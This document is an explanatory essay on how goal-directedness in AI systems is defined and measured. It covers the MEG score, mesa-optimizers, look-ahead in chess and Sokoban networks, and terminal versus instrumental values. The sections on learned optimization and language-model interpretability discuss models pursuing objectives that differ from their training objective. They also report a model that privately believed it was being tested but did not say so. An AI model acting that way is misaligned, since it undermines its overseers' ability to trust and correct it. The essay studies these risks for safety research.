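MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties any such measure should have. One is that the score doesn't change if we rescale the utility function or shift its zero point. A measure that fixed β at 1 would lack this property. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's preferences hadn't changed. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, it would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this because β can halve when the utilities double.

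The score ranges from 0, for a completely random policy, to the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if it always follows the only optimal policy. For ten decisions with four options each, the maximum is about 13.9 nats. A larger problem offers more opportunity to show a goal, so raw scores from different problems are not directly comparable.

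Finally, a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random one chooses every action with equal probability. The policy set contains only this policy, so predictions of the system's behaviour based on the goal are no better than guesses.

If nobody knows the system's utility function, we can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. The functions may also depend on things the system doesn't control, such as an instruction. An assistant that does whatever people ask may appear to have no consistent goal until we consider what they asked for.

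For a series of decisions, the value of an action must include what may follow it. The calculation works backwards from the last step:

value of an action = E[utility now + (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × value of next action))]

The sum is over the actions available at the next step. A computer can then find the best β by repeated adjustment, raising it when the real system gets more utility than the model policy and lowering it when the system gets less. If the utility function is known, this approaches the best possible fit. If the computer has to search for the utility function too, it may settle on one that isn't the best, and the result is then only a lower bound.

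### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing it one extra square upwards. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, they took the best policy and made it choose wrongly more and more often. The score for the true reward function fell from 2.4 nats at a 10% error setting to 0.2 at 50%. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best explained each policy, and those scores fell from 26.1 to 2.9 over the same range.

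The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large, given that the first policy was mostly optimal for the true reward. A likely reason is that these agents make mistakes equally often whether or not a mistake loses much reward, whereas the maximum entropy policies make most of their mistakes where they lose the least. An agent that sometimes steps off a cliff therefore looks almost indifferent to cliffs, and the network could fit a utility function that made such steps less surprising.

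The second experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal region:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward function (nats) | Score for the utility function the network found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the scores in the middle column fall because more policies do well, and easy success is weak evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. The score does rise again at four squares, however. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. This makes it look like an agent that wants only those squares, and that goal is harder to achieve by accident.

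The first row illustrates the problem with searching for a utility function. The best function should score at least as well as the true one, assuming the network can represent both, but the network's average score was lower than the true function's.

### What the score can miss

The experiments used a tiny world, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for larger problems. The method also requires researchers to run various policies in the system's environment, so recordings of past behaviour aren't enough.

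The choice of variables matters too. The wrong ones can hide a goal or create a trivial one, and even replacing a yes-or-no variable with a finer one can change the result. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was observed. For example, two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. More simply, if the cheese is usually on the right, the clockwork mouse that always goes right scores the full 0.69, because it is following the only optimal policy for finding the cheese. To show that the mouse isn't pursuing the cheese, we would have to move the cheese, as the causal test in *Discovering Agents* requires.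 If the cheese were usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the rest, and we included the likely side in the description of the situation, the mouse would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but leave this for later work.

Finally, a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as highly for wanting it as a mouse that always gets it. This is defensible if the score is meant to show whether the mouse's behaviour has anything to do with cheese. But it would be a bad way to check whether an AI shares our goals, because an AI perfectly opposed to them would get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this is easily fixed by making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

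### Cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test the measure on a series of awkward cases, some of which turn out not to be problems for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one doing its best. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But all policies have the same expected utility here, so the score is 0. They accept this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so every mouse is equally goal-directed. The mice are equally goal-directed only in that they all score 0, which indicates no goal-directedness. The real difficulty is that a mouse searching desperately for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, though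 it surely wants some. We could detect that desire by supplying cheese in some trials.

Next, they replace the mouse with a stone. It can't move, so random and optimal behaviour again coincide. They acknowledge that the result about influence may already cover this case, and it does if we describe the stone correctly. Its only option is to stay where it is, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its maximum score is 0. But if we list "left", "right" and "stay" as options and treat the stone as always choosing to stay, it scores about 0.41 nats as a cheese-avoider. Using the measure therefore requires knowing what the system could have done.

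In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the result about influence may not apply, because we could still describe the mouse as making choices that lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is 0 under that description too.

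The *granularity* of a goal is harder to settle. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it may want to eat it now or merely to claim it, and it may not want cheese at all, only an end to its hunger. MEG gives two goals the same score if they call for the same actions in every trial. An experiment can separate them if it makes them call for different ones, for example by offering the mouse other food, but there are endless further distinctions, and somebody has to think of each one.

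Dennett gives a reason not to worry too much about this. A customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer certainly wants beans, but probably didn't want any particular number of them before the waiter asked. A mouse might similarly want cheese without wanting it under any of the more precise descriptions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that observe each other's decisions and move at the same moment. They argue that this puts a loop in the causal graph, which makes the calculation intractable. But neither mouse can observe a decision that the other hasn't yet made. If the second mouse's policy is fixed, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate the score as usual. The difficulty returns if the mice keep adjusting to each other, because then there is no fixed policy to measure.

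### Goals and beliefs together

MEG takes the environment as known and varies only the goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) vary both. They start with a complete description of how a system would respond to any series of inputs, then look for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world together with an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability that this event happens at least once in that world, we may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting the event to happen.

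The mouse that always goes left is then easy to interpret as wanting cheese and believing that the cheese is always on the left. McGregor and colleagues show that every system has some interpretation of this kind, though it may be a trivial one, such as one in which success is impossible and all actions are equally good.

They also prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some teleo-environment exactly when the system is deterministic. This means that a clockwork toy has as strict an interpretation as a chess program. For a deterministic system, the proof imagines a world where only the system's actual behaviour can succeed, as in the triviality problem. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, the policies in it must be equally good, so the mixture is not the only optimal behaviour.

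McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, that their work calls into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. Their work shows that the calculation in "Agents and Devices" relies heavily on its penalties for contrived goals, since without them every deterministic device is also a perfect agent. It doesn't refute the calculation, which includes those penalties and already depends on the observer.

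The framework also implies that a system's beliefs can't be reliably inferred from its actions without considering its goal. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step, after which it enters world X. Otherwise it enters world Y. It can't tell which world it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that wants to succeed at least once should always choose B, even though it is probably in X, because its choice matters only in Y. It therefore behaves as if it were certain that it had not yet succeeded, although it believes that it probably has.

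For systems with limited memory, the best behaviour can be random. A driver who needs the second exit but can't remember passing the first will never take it by following a fixed rule. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit will take the second one a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that they can't always give such a system beliefs that update consistently. The puzzle is also a difficulty for MEG, because the coin-tossing driver scores 0 despite doing as well as possible.

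Levine describes two traditions that divide beliefs from goals in different ways. In economics and game theory, an agent has a model of the world and a utility function, and it maximizes expected utility. In a tradition from theoretical neuroscience, an agent is an *active predictor*. Its goal is a probability distribution g over what it would like to observe, and it chooses the policy with the lowest score on this formula:

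score = expected value of −log g(observations) − information expected from the observations

If a creature's distribution g gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C, the creature will find cold "surprising" and put on a coat. Minimizing the first term is the same as maximizing expected utility with log g as the utility, as in Wentworth's link between utility and description length.

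The traditions differ on the second term. A utility maximizer, as Levine describes it, values information only for its usefulness, while an active predictor values information directly. If an animal explores an empty room, an economist might look for a further purpose, while a neuroscientist of this school might treat the exploring as part of what the animal wants.

In both traditions, we can learn a lot about an agent's beliefs if we already know its goal. Levine's example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works better. To put numbers on it, suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who don't, while treatment B cures 50% of both groups. An experimenter gradually raises the probability that a patient has the condition. An agent that knows these figures and wants only cures will switch from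 B to A at 50%, where both treatments are equally likely to work.

Suppose it switches at 25% instead. If it wants only cures, it must have different beliefs about the treatments, for example overestimating A's cure rate by 20 percentage points. Or it might know the true rates but also care about cost, and value A's lower price as much as 20 extra points. Both explanations predict the same choice at every probability. Testing it with treatments that cost the same could distinguish them, but Levine reports that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't determine an agent's goal and its model of the world together.

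### Whether goals are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they think anyone who accepts Dennett's account has to agree. In their view, a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, and several interpretations can be equally valid if they all predict successfully.

Dennett himself disagrees. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though people can see it only if they adopt the right strategy for prediction. He compares the intentional stance with astrology, because anyone can choose to predict people's behaviour with either, but nobody can choose whether the predictions come true. Similarly, once two researchers agree on a mouse's options, its surroundings and the outcomes to consider, they can't reasonably disagree about whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69.

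Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the researchers have to make those choices first, and a bad choice can lead them to attribute a goal to something that has none, as the example of the stone shows. But this problem applies to the choice of model, not to every claim about goals. The hypothesis that Deep Blue was trying to lose at chess makes terrible predictions under any sensible choice of model.

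It is harder to choose between two interpretations that predict behaviour equally well. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot rank them, and they suspect the answer lies in the limits on what a real system can compute. For example, a goal that takes an hour to work out is a poor explanation of a move a system makes in a millisecond. Applying that kind of test requires knowing something about how the system arrives at its actions.

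## Search inside the system as the mark of an optimizer

Two systems can behave identically and work quite differently. One chess program might find its moves by working out what would follow from each, while another reads them from a very long list. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count only the first as an optimizer. Their definition has two parts:

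- The system searches internally through a set of options, such as possible outputs, plans or policies.
- It looks for options that score highly on an objective that it represents explicitly.

Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021). He also mentioned Dennett's intentional stance and Flint's essay as other attempts at something notoriously hard to define.

One reason to look at a system's workings instead of its results is that a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything. A more important reason is that results in familiar situations may not show what a system will do in new ones. Suppose engineers train a program to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A program that looks for doors will get the same scores as one that looks for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second program may walk competently to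 the furniture. Someone who could read the program's objective would know this beforehand.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that every system, even a brick, has an objective in the trivial sense that its behaviour maximizes something. They are interested in the objective that a system actually uses to choose. Their underlying worry is about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They use search as a stand-in for this because they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

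### The training process and the trained model

Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its score on some objective. The training process is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. The trained model may or may not be an optimizer itself. If it is, it is called a *learned optimizer*, or mesa-optimizer, and its objective can differ from the training objective because nobody wrote the model's objective into it directly.

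Optimization can produce a model that is not itself an optimizer. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a short set of rules is enough for perfect play, beginning with "complete a line of three if you can" and "otherwise block your opponent's line". Training could select a model that follows such rules because it never loses. The model would only have to recognize patterns on the current board, without considering later moves.

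Why would training ever produce a model that searches, then? Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it becomes worthwhile when a model faces many different situations. They illustrate this with a simple formula for the amount of optimization behind the model's behaviour in each situation:

optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

P is the total optimization, in bits, that the training process can apply, and N is the number of situations. The model applies x bits whenever it acts, and training has to use f(x) bits to produce a model that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into preparing good responses in advance and have to be divided among all N situations.

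To put numbers on it, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best amount of search then depends on N as follows:

| Situations (N) | Best x (bits) | Prepared in advance, per situation (bits) | Total per situation (bits) | Total without search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 situations, search adds almost nothing. With 200, it does all the work.

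The formula makes the extreme assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. In chess, a habit of looking for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) helps in countless positions, so training doesn't have to prepare for each position separately. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model, but they also predicted that a plain network that learned to play chess well, without any search program attached, would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally, considering moves, replies to those moves, and so on.

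Their second argument is that a general method for solving mazes can be a shorter program than a list of every turn in a long maze. A training process that favours simple models might therefore produce a maze-solver even if it used only one maze. But searching takes time, so a training process that favours fast models would tend to produce models that store the answers.

### Selection and control

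In the 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguished two activities that people call "optimization". In *selection*, a process can generate many candidates, evaluate them and keep the best. In *control*, the process has to steer a single course of events as it happens.

Finding the shortest order in which to visit five towns is a selection problem. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a program can add up the distances for each, keep the shortest, and discard the other 119 without losing anything.

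Landing a plane in a crosswind is a control problem. Suppose the plane is 40 metres left of the runway's centre line, and the autopilot removes a quarter of the remaining error each second. The error falls to 30 metres, then 22.5, then about 17. If a gust pushes the plane out to 25 metres, the autopilot keeps correcting from there. It has only one landing, so it can't try 120 and keep the best.

The route program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but this autopilot isn't. The autopilot represents something like a target (an error of zero) but doesn't search through alternatives. Its designers may well have searched, by testing thousands of steering rules in a simulator and keeping the best. In that case, selection produced a controller, as it can when gradient descent trains a network.

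Many systems combine selection and control. A delivery van's navigation program might compare all 120 routes on a map, but the van drives only one. Suppose the best route should take 52 minutes and the second best 55. If roadworks that aren't on the map add 25 minutes to the first, the program has correctly chosen the route with the shortest predicted time but sent the van the slower way. It may be able to recover by comparing the remaining routes again at the next junction, which makes it a controller that uses selection to decide each correction. Deep Blue is similar, since it can examine millions of continuations but can make each move in the real game only once.

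A safety inspector who looks only for search will miss pure controllers. A trained network could push its surroundings strongly towards some outcome using well-tuned reactions alone. It would probably handle obstacles unlike any in its training less well than a planner would, so search is a greater concern, but systems without it still matter for safety.

### Three hard cases

The solver that uses algebra to find the highest point of 6x − x² represents its objective, because the formula is in its memory. But it computes x = 3 directly, without trying any other value, so it is doubtful whether it searches.

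Newton's method, a standard way of improving an estimate step by step, makes it hard to draw a line here. The rule is:

new x = x − slope ÷ rate of change of the slope

For this function the slope is 6 − 2x and its rate of change is −2. At x = 10 the slope is −14, so the next estimate is 10 − (−14)/(−2) = 3. At x = 0 the slope is 6, so the next estimate is 0 − 6/(−2) = 3. One step is always enough for this function, though other functions need many. It would be odd to say that the method searches only when the problem is hard.

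We could instead use "search" for any calculation that uses an objective to pick a high-scoring option. This reading seems to suit Hubinger and colleagues' purpose better, because a system that could solve directly for the most effective plan would be at least as worrying as one that had to look through plans to find it.

Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 positions in which a player still has a move to make, and a lookup table with one good move for each would play perfectly. So would a program that searches every continuation, and if the table contained that program's moves, nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the right output for every input separately is never a learned optimizer. Finding the right row of a table is a kind of search, but for a match with the current position rather than for a move that leads to a win. To make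 the searching program try to lose, someone would only have to reverse its scores for winning and losing, whereas they would have to rewrite much of the table.

The case is harder if the table contains a score for every legal move and the program chooses the move with the highest score. The program then compares options using numbers stored inside it, so the definition, as worded, seems to include it. It would also include an image classifier that scores each possible label and outputs the top one. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization themselves, so they must mean more than picking the largest number. Perhaps the system has to work out the scores from an objective, such as winning. They don't specify what it takes to represent an objective, and they admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

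In the third case, a policy has memorized the results of earlier search. Chess programs often play their first moves from a stored "book" of openings, which people or other programs may have searched for a long time to find. A program doesn't search while it plays from its book, but it may start searching a few moves later, so whether it is an optimizer can change during a game. The book's moves were chosen to help win games, but that objective need not be represented anywhere in the book.

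If engineers train a network on the results of a search program, and the network then plays well in new positions, it can't just be repeating what it memorized. It may have learned good rules of thumb or learned to search, and we would have to look inside the network to tell which.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network receives only the current position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers. Even so, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its makers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so it is an example of the third hard case.

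Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

In each layer, the network calculates a separate set of numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, the activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*:

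1. They changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
2. They ran Leela on both positions and recorded the activations.
3. They ran it again on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. They measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the correct first move.

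Patching the destination of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. As expected, the first move's destination and the altered square also had large effects in some layers. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would bring 50% down to about 37%.

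They also looked at how the network passes information between squares. One number controls how much information a certain part of layer 12 carries from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting just that number to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In a third test, they trained a small separate model, called a *probe*, to work out the third move from Leela's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they gave it activations from a network with random parameters. This result shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the interventions.

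This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. It is weaker evidence about ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead. Their selection also favoured sacrifices, where the first two moves end on the same square. That happens in 83% of the chosen puzzles but only 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

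Following one line of play is not yet a search through options, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies a lot with the position. Together these results give some support to the 2019 prediction, but they don't show how the network scores the lines or whether anything in it represents winning.

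A network that looks ahead may also fail to act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the tests of Jenner and colleagues to puzzles whose solutions Leela had "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors (roughly, ingrained preferences for some kinds of move) override look-ahead. If so, an inspector who finds a search mechanism in a network would also need to know how often it determines the network's choices in order to predict its behaviour.

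### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner may make the level impossible, and it helps to plan ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a *recurrent* network, which carries some of its activations over from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected this kind of memory to make learned optimizers more likely, because a model could save intermediate results and take longer over its calculations.

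The network contains a representation of a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing this representation changes what the network does. Over the first few steps of a level, the plan becomes longer and better. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that training rewards this pacing. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, so the pacing is good evidence that the network works out at least part of its solution while it plays.

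*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network of this kind stores and extends its plans. The network's *channels* are grids of activations that correspond to the squares of the level. Activity in certain channels indicates where boxes will move, and the network's weights extend this activity from square to square.

The researchers tested their account on a level of 40 by 40 squares. The original network failed because its plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When they altered the weights so that the plan would extend farther without fading, the network solved the level. This repair is more informative than damaging the network would have been, because many kinds of damage could stop a network from solving a puzzle, but the researchers needed a fairly accurate idea of what caused this specific failure to fix it.

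The Sokoban results show the plan and how the network builds it more clearly than the chess results do, but they are less clear about whether the network represents an objective, which is the second half of the definition. A plan for moving boxes represents what the network is going to do, while an objective would represent what makes one plan better than another, such as having every box on a marked square. A network could build good plans by extending promising paths and abandoning blocked ones without ever scoring a whole plan. Whether that counts as search on a represented objective depends, as with the algebraic solver, on how literally we take the definition.

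### How far inspection reaches in language models

Language models are harder to inspect, because they are much larger and nobody can list the "moves" available to them. The best-known evidence of planning in one comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already contained possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word internally, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model had prepared an ending and written towards it. Having two candidates available is closer to search than having only one, though a plan for one line of verse is far from a lasting objective.

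Newer tools are designed to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

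A description like this could give an investigator the first hint of an unspoken plan. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Even an accurate description of what a model represents at one moment would not establish that the model had searched. An investigator would still have to identify the options and the objective, and show by intervention that the model uses the objective to choose among the options, as the chess and Sokoban researchers began to do.

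Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, no longer puts most of its effort into complete explanations of that kind. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

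Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers will still have to discover what the neurons do together. Jenner and colleagues knew where Leela kept its information about future moves but still could not describe its algorithm precisely.

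When a model compares several plans in writing, anyone can read the comparison. But models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey worries that written reasoning may reveal less, and therefore thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

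## How terminal and instrumental values are defined

An investigator who found an objective inside a network would still have to ask whether the network pursued it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with someone who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile away sells it, and driving there requires the car keys, so the shopper puts the keys in a pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The shopper no longer needs the keys but still wants chocolate, and so takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza.

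Yudkowsky first defines instrumental values as those desirable only for their expected consequences, and terminal values as those desirable regardless of their consequences. The keys, for example, were worth carrying only as a way to get chocolate. He then points out that this definition of terminal values is too strict. A man may want to save his sister's life for its own sake, yet let her die if saving her would make a black hole swallow the Earth. His wish to save her then depends on the consequences too, but it would be absurd to conclude that he never wanted her to live for its own sake.

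### Utilities and expected utilities

Yudkowsky avoids this problem by replacing the verbal definition with a calculation of expected utility. Suppose the sister has pneumonia, and her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Terminal values are the utilities used in the calculation. The resulting expected utilities belong to actions and also depend on beliefs.

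We can calculate the instrumental value of the car keys from expected utilities, using invented numbers. Getting chocolate after a drive is worth 8, a wasted drive −2, a delivered pizza 6, and staying at home with nothing 0. At first, the shopper is 90% sure that the shop has chocolate, so driving is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of chocolate after a drive | 8 | 8 |
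| Probability that the shop has chocolate | 0.9 | 0 |
| Expected utility of driving | 7 | −2 |
| Expected utility of ordering pizza | 6 | 6 |
| Value of having the keys | 1 | 0 |

The value of the keys is how much they raise the best expected utility the shopper can get. With the keys the shopper can get 7 and without them 6, so they are worth 1. If nobody delivered pizza, they would be worth 7. After the news they are worth nothing, with or without pizza delivery, although the shopper likes chocolate as much as before.

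A change in beliefs can therefore change a person's instrumental values without changing their terminal values. Yudkowsky thinks people often miss this in political arguments. Two people who disagree about banning guns may both want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would reduce it. Even "less crime" is probably not a terminal value, since people mostly want it for the sake of human lives and happiness.

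The distinction between utility and expected utility also helps answer an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But the original claim was about which outcomes have utility for her, and the reply shows only that her action had the highest expected utility. That would be true of anyone who maximizes expected utility, whatever they wanted. Her decision has to come from a state of her own mind, but she can still value her son's survival.

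*Terminal Value*, a wiki page by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek on the AI Alignment Forum, says that the terminal value of an AI with a utility function is the maximization of that function. This blurs a similar distinction, between maximizing the function and achieving the outcomes it scores highly. If the function gives 1 to winning at chess and 0 to losing, the AI's terminal value is winning. It would value the maximization itself only if the function also gave points for that.

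### Value along a chain of events

In the penicillin calculation, actions lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate events that could have instrumental value. Yudkowsky points out that instrumental values reappear when the calculation represents how one event leads to another. If being in the car usually lets a shopper reach the shop, however they got in, a planner can first look for a way into the car instead of comparing every possible sequence of movements. On this view, an instrumental value is a shortcut in planning, and a planner should drop it when the usual connection fails. For example, ripping off the car door with a steam shovel would get the shopper into the car but would not help them drive to the shop.

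Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes both kinds of value in terms of a web of causes and effects. We can usually assess an event's terminal value by looking at that event alone, while its instrumental value depends on what follows it, or on what someone expects to follow. Some good things are spread over time, and the article suggests assessing these by the history up to some point. Later events don't change that amount of good. In the black hole example, the sister's recovery is therefore still good, but the destruction of the Earth outweighs it.

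We can't add up the values along a chain of means and ends, because that counts the same good more than once. Suppose you find your keys, get into the car and drive to a shop for chocolate that has a value of 10. If nothing can go wrong and the drive has no drawbacks, each of the three steps leads to something worth 10. Adding their values to the chocolate's gives 40, though the chocolate is the only good thing here and is worth 10. An agent that chose plans by such totals would prefer a detour with two extra stages, which would score 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a chain from A to Z in which only Z is good for its own sake. Finding a shorter route to Z would not change the amount of value in the world.

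One event can have both kinds of value. If the shopper enjoys driving, the trip has some value even when the shop is empty. That enjoyment doesn't come from the chocolate, so adding it to the chocolate's value is correct.

### Ends, and where their value comes from

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we must want something for itself. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, this would go on to infinity and our desires would be "empty and vain". At most, this shows that each chain of reasons ends somewhere, and different chains could end in different places. Aristotle allows for several final ends but thinks some are more final than others. He says that we choose wealth and flutes for the sake of other things. We choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves, since we would still choose them if nothing resulted from them, but we also choose them for the sake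 of happiness. We choose happiness only for itself.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore was more interested in what is good than in what people choose. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he says that a useful thing may have good effects in some circumstances and bad ones in others, but that anything good in itself is good in every instance. To test whether something is good in itself, he suggested imagining that nothing else exists. He later held that a thing's value in itself depends only on its intrinsic properties, such as being round, and not on its relations to other things, such as being loved.

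Philosophers traditionally assumed that valuing something for its own sake was the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself, according to *A Distinction in Value* (1999). Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this assumption merges two contrasts:

- A thing's value is *intrinsic* if it has that value in itself, and *extrinsic* if the value comes from some other source.
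- A thing is a *final* good if people value it as an end, and an *instrumental* good if they value it as a means.

One of her examples is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they hope to have some day. They value it at least partly for its own sake, which makes it a final good. But its value is extrinsic, because it depends on how people respond to cold, on economics and on what mink symbolizes. Someone who confuses extrinsic value with instrumental value may conclude that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant is merely a means to pleasure.

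The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen from the same workshop would not matter to us in the same way, so the value does not come from the pen's own properties. The pen no longer leads to anything further, but unlike the car keys, it has not become worthless as a result.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that such things have final value. The pen has its special value because it was useful, and it was useful because what it brought about was good. Its value therefore depends on the value of something else, and he thinks final value can't depend on that. He calls the pen's value sentimental, and if he is right, the pen is now valuable neither as a means nor as an end.

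Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds a similar gap between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it instrumentally. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake, but he isn't using the ring to produce some effect either. Langton therefore treats instrumental valuing as one type of valuing for the sake of something else.

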